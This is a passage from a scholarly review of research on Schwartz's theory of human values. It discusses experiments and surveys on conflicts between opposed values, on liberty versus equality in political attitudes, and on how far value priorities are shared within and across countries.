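| Self-transcendence | 2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | 2.33 | 0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | 2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | 0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | 2.74 |

When one value type rises in a ranking, others must fall. If no type were specially opposed to the promoted one, each of the other three would have fallen by roughly 0.8 places. Instead, the opposite type accounted for almost all of the fall, and the remaining two did not differ significantly from the control group. This pattern was not in the invented rankings, which placed the opposite type about as low as the two unrelated ones.

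In surveys across countries, people who prioritize openness tend to give more weight to self-enhancement than to self-transcendence. Maio and colleagues did not find this difference when they promoted openness, as both changed by the same small amount relative to the control group (−0.24). The experiment had only about 33 people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, openness and self-enhancement may go together in surveys because of upbringing and circumstances, and a change in how much a person values one may not itself move the other in the same direction.

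The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence of inner conflict. First, because participants ranked the values, the results don't show whether wealth came to matter less to them or only less than honesty. Second, a student who has just read that her peers care about the welfare of all human beings may assume that they don't care much for wealth or authority, and adjust her own ranking to match. She would then be using her knowledge of which values usually go together, without feeling any conflict between her own values.

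Emotions can shift values. In Cheung (2010), *The Motivational and Emotional Dynamics of Social Values*, sadness about a death made self-transcendence more important and self-enhancement less important, but sadness about a failure did not. Moral disgust, for instance at terrorists, had the same effect as sadness about a death, while disgust at poor hygiene did not. Shame about a moral lapse raised conservation and lowered openness. Copying peers cannot explain these results, because participants had no information about what other people thought. However, the emotion may have acted on each value separately. A death in the family can remind people both how much they love their relatives and how little money helps, without either thought displacing the other.

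Such changes may not last. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, argue that a single event usually changes values only temporarily, because people seldom think about their values and soon fall back on familiar ones. They cite Verkasalo and colleagues, who compared matched groups of Finnish pupils and students before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Security had become more important and stimulation, on the other side of the circle, less important, but security later returned to its earlier level. Rokeach's original version of the ranking procedure produced changes that lasted more than six months, but Maio and colleagues measured values only within the session.

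### Priming a value and watching what people do

In their other four experiments, Maio and colleagues used priming instead of trying to change participants' values. Priming means bringing an idea to mind in one task and measuring its influence on a later, apparently unrelated one. Participants unscrambled sentences or memorized lists that contained either value words or neutral words, such as the names of furniture. If opposed values inhibit each other, priming a value should increase behaviour that serves it and reduce behaviour that serves its opposite.

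In one experiment, students primed with security or self-direction received a leaky pen and sticky old crayons, with cleaning wipes beside them. They scored 4 for cleanliness if they asked for a new pen or used the wipes during the first task, and 1 if they never did. Another gave students 48 quiz questions and measured curiosity as the proportion of unknown answers they asked to learn more about. The largest priming experiment measured modesty by asking students to compare themselves with the average student on good and bad traits.

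The last experiment measured two behaviours. After memorizing achievement or benevolence words, students searched for words in a grid for five minutes. A researcher then told them he had run out of money and asked whether they would take part in another study unpaid, for anything from 10 minutes to two hours.

The table compares the groups. Its last column gives the probability (*p*) that the opposed-prime and control groups would differ at least this much if the prime had no effect.

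| People | Behaviour | Matching value primed | Control | Opposed value primed | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | Claiming fewer bad traits than others (low scores are modest) | 109.6 (tradition) | 116.6 | 121.4 (stimulation) | Below 0.05 |
| 58 | Cleanliness | 3.21 (security) | 2.84 | 2.30 (self-direction) | About 0.08 |
| 60 | Curiosity | 0.46 (self-direction) | 0.36 | 0.24 (security) | About 0.08 |
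| 112 | Words found (standardized) | 0.71 (achievement) | −0.17 | −0.54 (benevolence) | About 0.07 |
| 112 | Time volunteered (standardized) | 0.85 (benevolence) | −0.13 | −0.73 (achievement) | Below 0.01 |

All five differences point in the predicted direction, but only two are significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The result for modesty also appeared only when students rated themselves on bad traits, and the primes made no significant difference to ratings on good traits such as intelligence. In the experiments on cleanliness and curiosity, with about 20 people per group, the two primed groups differed clearly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. These experiments therefore cannot establish whether a prime suppressed the opposed behaviour, encouraged the matching one, or did a little of both.

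The results of the last experiment are much stronger, perhaps too strong. Memorizing a few value words raised the matching behaviour by 0.88 and 0.98 standard deviations compared with the control group. Weingarten and colleagues (2016) found an average effect of about 0.35 across 133 word-priming studies. The task may have done more than prime the values, because participants learned them next to adjectives such as "excellent" and "perfect" and so also rehearsed praise of them. Some may also have guessed what the experimenter hoped to see, although the researchers excluded five people who voiced suspicion.

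Failed replications of other priming studies are another reason for caution. The word search came from a study by Bargh and colleagues (2001), in which words about success improved performance. Harris and colleagues (2013) repeated that study twice and found no effect either time. Several other well-known priming results have also failed when independent teams repeated them. A thesis by Cheung, a co-author of Maio's, does not count as an independent repetition because it appears to describe the same experiments on modesty, cleanliness and curiosity.

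If the priming effects are real, the experiments show that attention to one goal makes people less likely to notice or take up chances to pursue another, even when they have time for both. These are not action conflicts in the sense used here, because finding words in a grid did not prevent anyone from volunteering ten minutes later. Maio and colleagues think the priming effects may matter for campaigns. Many ways of saving energy also save money, but people may see them as a sacrifice for humanity and resist them after thinking about their own interests.

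### Changes over months and years

Outside the laboratory, a person may have several experiences at once that encourage opposing values. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, nevertheless expected that as one value became more important to a person, opposing values would become less important. They consider someone who has come to care more about both conformity and self-direction. This person feels torn whenever they receive an objectionable order from a manager or see a colleague obey one. A single dilemma may change nothing, but after many, the person will probably come to favor one value at the expense of the other.

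The researchers tested this in four groups of people who reported their values twice. For each person and value, they subtracted the first score from the second and examined which changes went together. They also made a multidimensional scaling (MDS) map of the changes, first without constraints and then with every value forced into the region of its higher-order value. If this constraint hardly increases the misfit, the changes agree with the theory.

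| People | Time between surveys | Misfit of free map | Misfit of forced map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school students in Germany and neighbouring countries | 9 months | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| 129 first-year students in England | 1 year | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 119 first-year students in England | 3 months | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.09 | 0.12 |

In all four groups, when one value became more important to people, the opposing values tended to become less important. Imposing the theoretical map of values on the data worsened the fit most in the group of 119 people retested after only three months. People may need more time to work through their dilemmas, but in a group this small the difference may also be due to chance.

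Measured changes contain so much random error that it is surprising any pattern appeared. If a score has a reliability of 0.70 and correlates at 0.60 with the same person's later score, only about a quarter of the variation in measured change is real change. In the school sample, the correlations between the first and second surveys ranged from 0.58 to 0.68.

The most consistent departure from the circle was that universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of the four groups. People who came to care more about universalism tended to care less about self-direction, although the two are neighbours and both count as growth values. Changes in universalism were also more negatively related to power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation than changes in benevolence were. The division between social and personal focus seems to dominate changes within people, as it dominates differences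 between people in most countries. Bardi and colleagues suggest that when equality or the environment becomes more important to people, they first think of the convenience they will have to give up. They think that what universalism and self-direction share, such as reliance on one's own judgement, may take longer to have an effect.

Group averages can hide these individual trade-offs. During their first three months at university, students on average came to give higher priority to both power and universalism, which are on opposite sides of the circle. Some students may have moved towards power and others towards universalism, with both groups giving less priority to something else.

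These studies come closer to measuring inner conflict than a single survey does, but they share two limits. First, three of them used centred scores and the Australian one asked people to choose the most and least important values from short lists, so in all four some values had to fall when others rose. Bardi and colleagues rightly reply that this arithmetic does not determine which values fall, but it does make the falls relative, as in Maio's experiment. Second, the studies do not show that a rise in one value caused the fall in another. The Australians who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement, changed their values more (r = 0.25), and one event can easily push two values in opposite directions.

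### Values in everyday acts

Schwartz explains the circle in terms of actions, so the most direct test is to ask people about their values while they act. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) did this with 374 people and 13,873 everyday acts in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*. They distinguish a value trait, which is a person's lasting priority, from a value state, which is how much a value matters to the person during a particular act.

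Skimina (2020) describes the procedure in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*. For a week, participants' phones prompted them seven times a day to report what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, who was with them, how free they felt, what emotions they had, and how important various values were in what they were doing.

The values that mattered to people in an activity formed Schwartz's circle only when they had chosen the activity freely. The theory predicts this difference, because a person who has no choice cannot trade one value for another. The words were the same in both cases, which makes a purely verbal explanation less likely. The order of importance differed greatly from that in ordinary questionnaires, so what matters to people at a given moment seems to depend more on the situation than on their general priorities.

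These momentary reports can also show links that do not appear when people are compared with one another. In Skimina's example, people who pray often do not generally care more than others about those close to them, but while people are praying, caring matters more to them than at other times, perhaps because they are praying for their families.

Comparing acts across a whole sample still mixes differences between people with differences within one person from moment to moment. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, separated the two using three partly overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults. They argue that Schwartz's theory is about differences within a person, such as whether conformity matters less to someone at times when self-direction matters more. The structures they found for these momentary differences,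 for lasting priorities and for differences between people all agreed with the circle to some degree, but deviated from it in places.

This is the best available evidence that values compete when people act, but it is indirect because participants reported which values mattered in an activity, not which ones it harmed. Someone who spends the evening painting may rate self-direction high and conformity low because nobody asked anything of them that evening.

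### Holding both of two opposed values

Some people seem to need two opposed values. In a reasonable thought experiment, Coelho and colleagues point out that general practitioners presumably have to value both achievement and benevolence to succeed, and that the two values might even appear next to each other on a map made from doctors' answers.

A doctor's priorities show that a conflict between values depends on which actions are available, but they do not refute the circle if most people's priorities differ. A surgeon who practises a difficult operation until she is the best in the country serves both achievement and her patients. She faces an action conflict when a frightened patient wants to talk and she has a paper to finish. Her profession is organized so that one act often serves both values, while someone who sells insurance on commission may find fewer such acts. Maio and colleagues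 make a similar point about wealth and helpfulness, which may seem more compatible after thinking about philanthropists than about corporate leaders.

If opposed values conflict within a person, people who hold both strongly should be worse off. In *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, Arens, Christoffel and Stangier (2022) compared 209 outpatients of a psychotherapy clinic in Frankfurt with 209 Germans of similar age and sex from the European Social Survey. They counted a rating as high if it was above the 75th percentile. A person had an incompatible pattern if, for instance, their ratings were high for at least one self-enhancement value and at least one self-transcendence value.

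Patients had such patterns more often. The difference was clear for self-enhancement and self-transcendence (χ² = 11.97) but doubtful for openness and conservation. Arens and colleagues report a *p* of 0.049 for the second comparison, but their χ² of 3.67 corresponds to about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Even the clear difference may arise simply because patients gave power and achievement higher priority than the others did, while giving benevolence and universalism about the same priority. More patients would then pass the cut-off for self-enhancement, and therefore both cut-offs, even if nothing about the combination itself were unusual. The study also cannot show whether inner conflict made people ill or illness changed their priorities. Nobody asked the participants whether they felt torn.

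The evidence for inner conflict is uneven. Unfolding analyses show that most people's priorities lean to one side of the circle. The ranking experiment and the repeated surveys support the claim that when a value becomes more important to someone, opposing values become relatively less important. This is the most secure finding about single individuals because different methods agree on it. Reports from everyday life suggest that values also conflict when people decide how to act, but the priming experiments are too fragile to add much. A stricter test would give people real choices in which serving one value means sacrificing another by a known amount, and vary that amount.

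## Liberty and equality on the value map

Philosophers' standard example of conflicting values is liberty against equality. Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, quotes the economist Lester Thurow's version. In Thurow's version, a government that wanted to raise the incomes of the poorest as far as possible would have to take away everyone else's liberty to choose their own work and make them take whichever jobs helped the poorest most.

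On Schwartz's circle, however, the two are close together. His older survey includes "freedom" as an item of self-direction and "equality" as an item of universalism, the neighbouring value. In the 97 samples Schwartz had collected by 1994, freedom appeared in the self-direction region 84% of the time and equality in the universalism region 76% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that Thurow describes an action conflict, in which one law cannot fully serve both liberty and equality. The circle shows which priorities go together across people, and a person can care about both values without conflict until a law forces a choice between them. Schwartz thinks self-direction and universalism share a motive, because both involve trusting one's own judgement and being comfortable with diversity.

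The word "freedom" also has more than one meaning. Respondents rate it as a guiding principle in their own lives, and in their answers it groups with creativity, curiosity and choosing one's own goals. Thurow's example concerns economic freedom, where Tetlock thinks the trade-off with equality is sharpest. Someone who wants to think for herself does not necessarily want low taxes. Wealth and authority are the values most opposed to equality on the circle.

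### Rokeach's two-value model

Rokeach, whose survey Schwartz built on, treated freedom and equality as independent of each other. In his model, supporters of the main twentieth-century ideologies differ in how high they rank each value. Democratic socialists rank both high, and fascists rank both low. Supporters of laissez-faire capitalism rank freedom high and equality low, while communists do the reverse.

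Tetlock used this model to predict that people who care about both values would reason about policy in more complex ways than people who care about only one, because they have to weigh the two values instead of easily dismissing one. He tested this with confidential interviews that the political scientist Robert Putnam had held with British members of parliament in 1967. Coders who did not know the hypothesis scored ten paragraphs from each of 89 members on a scale from 1 (one simple rule) to 7 (several considerations and how they interact).

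Moderate socialists had the highest scores, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives scored lowest and did not differ significantly from each other. This fits the model, but Tetlock inferred the members' values from their politics instead of measuring them. Labour was also in government at the time, which may have given its moderates more compromises to explain.

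In *A Historical Confirmation Of Rokeach's Findings During The 1960s And 1970s*, Greenwood, Murphy and colleagues (2006) measured values directly by asking 1,476 students, co-workers, friends and acquaintances to rank Rokeach's 18 terminal values around the time of the 2004 American presidential election. Democrats ranked equality higher than Republicans did, and freedom lower. Greenwood and colleagues connect the Republican preference for freedom with low taxes and opposition to government programmes. If their respondents also understood freedom that way, the study measured something closer to economic freedom than to self-direction.

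Rokeach's model is weakest in its claim that freedom and equality are independent. Schwartz cites a study in which longer scales for the two values correlated at 0.43, though rating habits may account for some of this. He also cites many studies in which how much people valued freedom did not help predict their politics once researchers knew how they felt about equality. One likely reason is that nearly everyone in the countries studied values freedom. According to Greenwood and colleagues, American voters of every party ranked it as important in the 1960s.

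Describing political opinion may still require two dimensions, even if freedom and equality as Rokeach measured them are not the right pair. Evans, Heath and Lalljee proposed two for Britain in *Measuring values in the British electorate* (1996). One runs from socialist to laissez-faire and sets equality against an unrestrained market, while the other runs from libertarian to authoritarian and sets personal freedom against authority.

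Schwartz's proposal is similar. He expects people who put self-direction above tradition to want a government that protects individual freedoms, and people who put tradition first to want one that protects the existing order. He expects people's views on whether a government should redistribute wealth or let people keep what they earn to depend instead on how they rank universalism and power. A survey in Israel supported the first prediction but could not test the second, because the Israeli parties differed little on redistribution.

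### Where the political conflict appears

Schwartz, Caprara and colleagues (2013), in *Basic Personal Values Underlie and Give Coherence to Political Values*, tested such predictions with about 8,500 adults in 15 countries. Respondents rated the 40 portraits of the PVQ-40, and the researchers centred these ratings. Respondents also said how much they agreed with statements about eight "political values", or views about how government and society should work.

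For example, one statement about free enterprise was "The freer the market is from government interference the better". One about civil liberties was that people should be free to be and believe whatever they want, and one about law and order was that the police should have more powers.

The table shows how six of the ten basic values correlated with four of the political values. The first figure in each cell is for 12 countries without a communist past, and the second is for Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine.

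| Basic value | Equality | Free enterprise | Civil liberties | Law and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.34 / 0.31 | −0.28 / −0.12 | 0.30 / 0.22 | −0.30 / −0.02 |
| Self-direction | 0.10 / −0.05 | −0.21 / 0.04 | 0.18 / 0.08 | −0.33 / −0.21 |
| Hedonism | 0.02 / −0.24 | −0.02 / 0.16 | 0.09 / −0.10 | −0.13 / −0.11 |
| Power | −0.20 / −0.29 | 0.11 / 0.11 | −0.08 / −0.16 | 0.00 / −0.10 |
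| Security | −0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / −0.12 | −0.21 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| Tradition | −0.09 / 0.13 | 0.17 / −0.09 | −0.23 / −0.05 | 0.34 / 0.22 |

In the 12 countries, people who put universalism first tended to favour both equality and civil liberties. Universalism even predicted support for civil liberties better than self-direction did. People who put self-direction first tended to oppose free enterprise, although a free market gives individuals more choice. Supporters of free enterprise put relatively more weight on power, security and tradition.

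People who favour equality and people who favour civil liberties tend to have much the same priorities across all ten values (the two sets of ten correlations correlate at about 0.87). People who favour civil liberties and people who favour free enterprise tend to have nearly opposite priorities (about −0.97). So two things that people call liberty are on opposite sides of the value map, and equality is on the same side as civil liberties. Because these figures compare value profiles, they do not mean that nearly everyone who favours civil liberties rejects the free market.

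The ten basic values accounted for 21% of the differences in views on equality in the 12 countries, and 18% of the differences in views on free enterprise. Age, sex, education and income together accounted for only 3% and 6%, respectively. Some of the overlap between universalism and views on equality is unsurprising, because one universalism portrait describes someone who wants everyone to be treated justly. The link between universalism and opposition to free enterprise is more informative, because no portrait mentions markets.

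The researchers had planned to balance the political statements with others worded the opposite way, but dropped those because they fitted the statistical models badly. As a result, someone who agrees with everything scores high on both civil liberties and law and order. Centring corrects for this habit in the basic values but not in the political scores. If traditional people agree with statements more readily, that could inflate the correlation between tradition and law and order, but it could not explain why tradition goes with less support for civil liberties.

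Most samples were also more educated and urban than their countries' populations. But the German sample was nationally representative, and the results for 46 of the 49 predictions tested there were in the expected direction.

### The conflict after communism

In Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine, people's economic views relate to their values differently. Support for equality correlated positively with all five values that have a social focus, including security and tradition, and negatively with all five that have a personal focus. Support for free enterprise showed the reverse pattern, although self-direction was nearly unrelated to either view.

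The split over the free market comes closer to the conflict philosophers describe between liberty and equality. People who put pleasure, excitement or success first favored the free market, while those who put other people or social stability first favored equality. But those who put universalism first tended to support both equality and civil liberties.

Schwartz and colleagues had predicted most of these differences. Communist governments justified themselves by promising economic security through equality, so people who value security may have come to associate it with equality. The market economy then brought insecurity and constant change. In the other countries, conservative politicians favour free enterprise and describe government involvement in business and welfare as interference in people's lives. This may explain why the free market appeals to people there who value tradition.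 Kulin and Seymer (2014) also study how the framing of political issues in each country affects the link between values and attitudes in *What's Driving the Public?*.

The most striking reversal was in the correlation between universalism and "traditional morality", the view that society should protect religious, moral and family values. It was 0.25 in the three post-communist countries and −0.21 in the other 12. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that because communist governments had suppressed religion, defending tradition became a way to express tolerance.

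A simpler explanation may be that the three countries were poorer than most of the others. In poorer countries generally, the division between growth and self-protection weakens, and universalism groups with tradition and security. But the three countries were also formerly communist, so the study cannot separate the two explanations. Basic values also explained only 6% of the variation in support for free enterprise there.

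### What each questionnaire can detect

Some survey questions create a conflict by forcing a choice. DataFirst, a South African data archive, lists the answers to a question that asked people whether they put freedom above equality or equality above freedom. Of the 2,580 who gave an opinion, 57% chose freedom, 36% chose equality and 7% chose neither. Someone who values both very highly still has to pick one, and the answer doesn't show whether the choice was hard.

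Ratings have the opposite problem, because they let people avoid the choice. The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite asked people to rate 18 goals for society and found two factors, which she called "international harmony and equality" and "national strength and order". These factors resemble universalism and security, which Schwartz regards as opposed, but they correlated positively in all three of her samples (0.12 to 0.38).

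Schwartz attributes the positive correlations to rating habits. In his own data, universalism and security also correlate slightly positively in raw ratings, but negatively once he corrects for these habits. He adds that in Braithwaite's study the two factors had opposite relationships with voting and with attitudes to crime and redistribution.

In *The value balance model and democratic governance*, Braithwaite (2009) argues that most people do not favour one value orientation over the other. "Dualists" hold both strongly, and "relativists" hold both weakly. Both groups tend to be in the political centre, but dualists engage constructively in political disputes while relativists show little commitment to making democracy work. Centring scores on each person's own mean would hide the difference between the two groups.

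The conflict between liberty and equality cannot appear in other instruments. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart measured a single dimension from materialism to postmaterialism. Materialists give priority to order and economic stability, while postmaterialists care about individual freedom, citizen involvement, equality and the environment. Liberty and equality are therefore at the same end of the scale. Schwartz matches materialism with security and power, and postmaterialism with universalism and self-direction, which is close to his own division between self-protection and growth.

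Inglehart and Christian Welzel later used the World Values Survey to place countries on a map with two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other, which incorporates postmaterialism, runs from survival to self-expression. Self-expression includes both individual choice and equal treatment of women and minorities, so this map also combines much of what people mean by liberty and equality.

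The Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory sorts 18 values by the needs they express and the kind of goal they serve. None of them is called liberty or equality.

| Needs | Personal goals | Central goals | Social goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving | Excitement: emotion, pleasure, sexuality | Suprapersonal: beauty, knowledge, maturity | Interactive: affection, belonging, support |
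| Survival | Promotion: power, prestige, success | Existence: health, stability, survival | Normative: obedience, religiosity, tradition |

In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) set out to compare seven value questionnaires using 271 psychology students in Cardiff. They had to drop four because the items within each scale did not agree well enough in Inglehart's and two others, and Rokeach's overlapped too much statistically. That left Schwartz's 19 values, Gouveia's six types and a task in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger.

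Schwartz's and Gouveia's values overlapped a good deal. Gouveia's normative values correlated at 0.71 with Schwartz's tradition, and promotion correlated at 0.59 with power over people. A joint map roughly reproduced Schwartz's four higher-order values but fitted poorly, with a stress of 0.25. Adding a third dimension reduced the stress to 0.16. Hanel and colleagues think the extra dimension reflects the different question formats, since it mostly separated the two questionnaires.

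The points task is the closest this study comes to a real choice about equality. Students who usually split the points evenly scored higher on Schwartz's concern for justice and equality (a correlation of 0.24) and lower on power over resources (−0.17). Splitting them evenly was almost unrelated to self-direction, or wanting to decide for oneself (0.07 for thought and 0.10 for action). These correlations are small, but they are consistent with the political data, in which power conflicts with equality more than self-direction does.

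Schwartz's questionnaire also predicted behaviour best. It accounted for 23% of the variation in how often students reported acting to protect the environment, compared with 8% for Gouveia's, after adjusting for the number of values in each. For self-reported helping, the figures were 14% and 6%. But the best predictor of environmental behaviour was a value about caring for nature, which Gouveia's list lacks. None of the outcomes was political, so the comparison cannot show which model best describes disputes over liberty and equality.

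### Countries and individuals

The questionnaires Hanel and colleagues dropped included Geert Hofstede's, which measures national cultures. Its alpha was at most 0.29, which would be poor for a test of individuals. But Hofstede argued that his dimensions exist only between countries, so items that correlate across countries need not correlate among students in Cardiff.

An invented example shows why. Three people in each of three countries rate freedom and equality from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the freedom rating first.

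| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| C | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |

Within every country, the correlation between the two ratings is −1, because people who care more about freedom care less about equality. Across the country averages, it is +1. Perhaps schools in country C promote both values, while its citizens still disagree about which comes first. If all nine people were pooled, the correlation would be zero.

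These figures are all correct. When countries have equal numbers of respondents, the covariance in the pooled data is the average covariance within countries plus the covariance between their averages. Here the two terms are −2/3 and +2/3, so the pooled covariance is zero. One therefore cannot infer from a country's place on the Inglehart–Welzel map whether its citizens trade liberty against equality, or from a trade-off among citizens that people in freer countries care less about equality on average.

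For this reason, Schwartz uses a separate model for national cultures. He averages each survey item within a country, correlates these averages across countries and maps the correlations. The model's seven orientations form three contrasts. Intellectual and affective autonomy oppose embeddedness in the group, egalitarianism opposes hierarchy, and harmony with the world opposes mastery over it.

Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object to using country averages. Suppose half of a country's people put self-direction first and conformity last, and the other half do the reverse. Their average would look like that of a country where everyone is indifferent between the two. Averages can show that people in one country give a value more weight overall than people in another, but not how much people within a country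 agree.

Witte and colleagues instead compare each person with ten ideal rankings derived from the circle. In the ideal ranking for stimulation, for example, hedonism and self-direction tie for second place, while conformity, tradition and security come last. The researchers assign each person to the ranking that best matches their answers, if the correlation is at least 0.50, and count the people of each type in each country. Using European Social Survey data, they found two dimensions of national difference, "alteration" against "preservation" and "amenability" against "dominance". This method makes it possible to distinguish a divided country from an indifferent one, but it treats everyone assigned to the same type as identical, however strongly they hold their values.

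## How far people and countries agree on priorities

Two values can be strongly opposed in a population whose members hardly disagree. Suppose everyone in a village has a centred score between 0.9 and 1.1 for self-direction and between −0.3 and −0.1 for conformity, and villagers who score higher on the first score lower on the second by the same amount. The correlation is −1, yet all the villagers put self-direction far above conformity. A correlation does not depend on the average scores or their spread, so researchers need other measures of how much people disagree.

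### The ranking most countries share

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared average ratings on the Schwartz Value Survey from 63 nations. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, teachers from 56 and students from 54. They adjusted each sample's ratings to remove national differences in how people used the scale.

| Basic value | National samples | Teachers | Students |
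|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Schwartz and Bardi tested how well these averages describe individual countries by correlating each country's ten ratings with the average of the other countries. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The ranking depends somewhat on the choice of items. When they randomly split the items into two halves 20 times, the ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.82 on average, after a correction for length.

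Even when two groups' ratings correlate at 0.9, the values they rate highest can differ greatly. Singaporean teachers' ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of teachers elsewhere, but the Singaporeans rated security highest and self-direction, which is second worldwide, only fifth. Much of the agreement comes from values that nearly everyone rates low. Among only the five values that teachers worldwide rate highest, the Singaporean and worldwide ratings correlate at about −0.12. American students' ratings also correlated at 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, yet the Americans put hedonism third and universalism seventh, the reverse of the worldwide order.

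The clearest exception to the common ranking is sub-Saharan Africa. In every black African sample, teachers and students on average rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Respondents in some of these samples, such as those from Nigeria and Uganda, did not clearly distinguish several of the ten values, so their ratings may be unreliable. But priorities in the African samples correlated on average at 0.92 (teachers) and 0.94 (students) with those in the rest of the region, compared with 0.80 and 0.73 with those worldwide. Careless answers are unlikely to produce such close agreement, so the region seems to have its own shared ranking.

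Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what groups need to survive. Families depend on cooperation more than any other group does, so they teach helpfulness and honesty early and often. Universalism also supports cooperation, but mainly with outsiders, and it can threaten loyalty when groups are in conflict. This explanation is plausible, although they proposed it after seeing the ranking. People may also put benevolence above power because it sounds better. Research in Finland and Israel found that people who tend to present themselves favourably do not rate values as more important than other people do. Because that research compared respondents with each other, it cannot rule out a wish to look good that nearly everyone shares.

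Schwartz and Cieciuch found a similar ranking with the newer questionnaire for 19 values. The table gives the average centred scores of their 49 cultural groups. Half of the groups lie between the two quartiles.

| Value | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Self-direction: action | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
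| Self-direction: thought | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Universalism: concern | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Security: societal | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Security: personal | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Hedonism | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Achievement | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Face | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Universalism: nature | −0.24 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Stimulation | −0.29 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
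| Conformity: interpersonal | −0.34 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Humility | −0.33 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Conformity: rules | −0.46 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Tradition | −0.94 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| Power: resources | −1.59 | −1.33 | −0.99 |
| Power: dominance | −1.56 | −1.40 | −1.11 |

In the finer division, universalism ranks high because of concern for justice and tolerance, while protecting nature ranks only twelfth. Groups differ most in how much they value tradition and power over resources, and least in how much they value personal security. Conformity ranks lower than in the older data, but this does not necessarily mean that people have become less conformist, because the older survey measured it partly by politeness and honouring one's parents, and different people answered.

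### Disagreement within countries

Countries can have similar average priorities even when individuals disagree widely. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examined three data sets: students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. It found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and only conformity varied as expected of a value that belongs to a shared national culture. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reported that a person's country accounted, on average, for only 2–12% of the variation between individuals.

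This percentage is

*B* / (*B* + *W*)

where *B* is the variance of the country averages and *W* is the variance among people within a country. The average squared difference between two people's ratings is 2*W* if they come from the same country and 2*W* + 2*B* if they come from different ones. With a share of 12%, the typical difference between compatriots is therefore √0.88, or about 94%, of the typical difference between people from two countries. With a share of 2%, it is 99%. Knowing that two strangers are compatriots is little help in predicting whether they have the same priorities.

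Random error makes the share of variation between countries look smaller than it is, because it adds to the differences between individuals but largely cancels out in a country's average. If 40% of the variation in answers were random error, a measured share of 12% would correspond to 20% of the real variation (0.12/0.60). This matters most for the World Values Survey, which has one portrait per value. Even after this correction, most of the variation would lie within countries.

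Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, measured how much the answers of two groups overlap. If both groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the overlap is

2Φ(−*d*/2)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A gap of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually describe as medium-sized, leaves an overlap of 80%.

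One study compared every pair among 60 countries, using 86,272 answers to the World Values Survey on 22 variables, including the ten basic values. The answers from two countries overlapped by 84% on average. The overlap was about 90% between religious denominations and 96–97% between groups that differed in age, income, education or sex. Country therefore makes more difference than any of these, but still not much. The average gap between two countries was 0.39 standard deviations. If country averages follow a bell curve, about 11% of the variation lies between countries, which is within Fischer and Schwartz's range.

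Some groups within societies differ from each other more than the average pair of countries does. People born in 1946 or earlier and those born after 1990 overlapped by only 65% on stimulation.

A large overlap does not mean that people agree, because two countries also overlap completely if both are divided in the same way.

### What the questionnaires allow researchers to compare

Comparisons between countries also assume that a questionnaire works in the same way everywhere. To test this assumption, researchers treat each answer as

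answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the person's underlying value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer at a fixed level of that value. For example, one portrait describes a woman who thinks it important to obey all the laws. A translation that makes her sound less strict may raise the intercept by half a point, because people rate her higher without caring more about rules.

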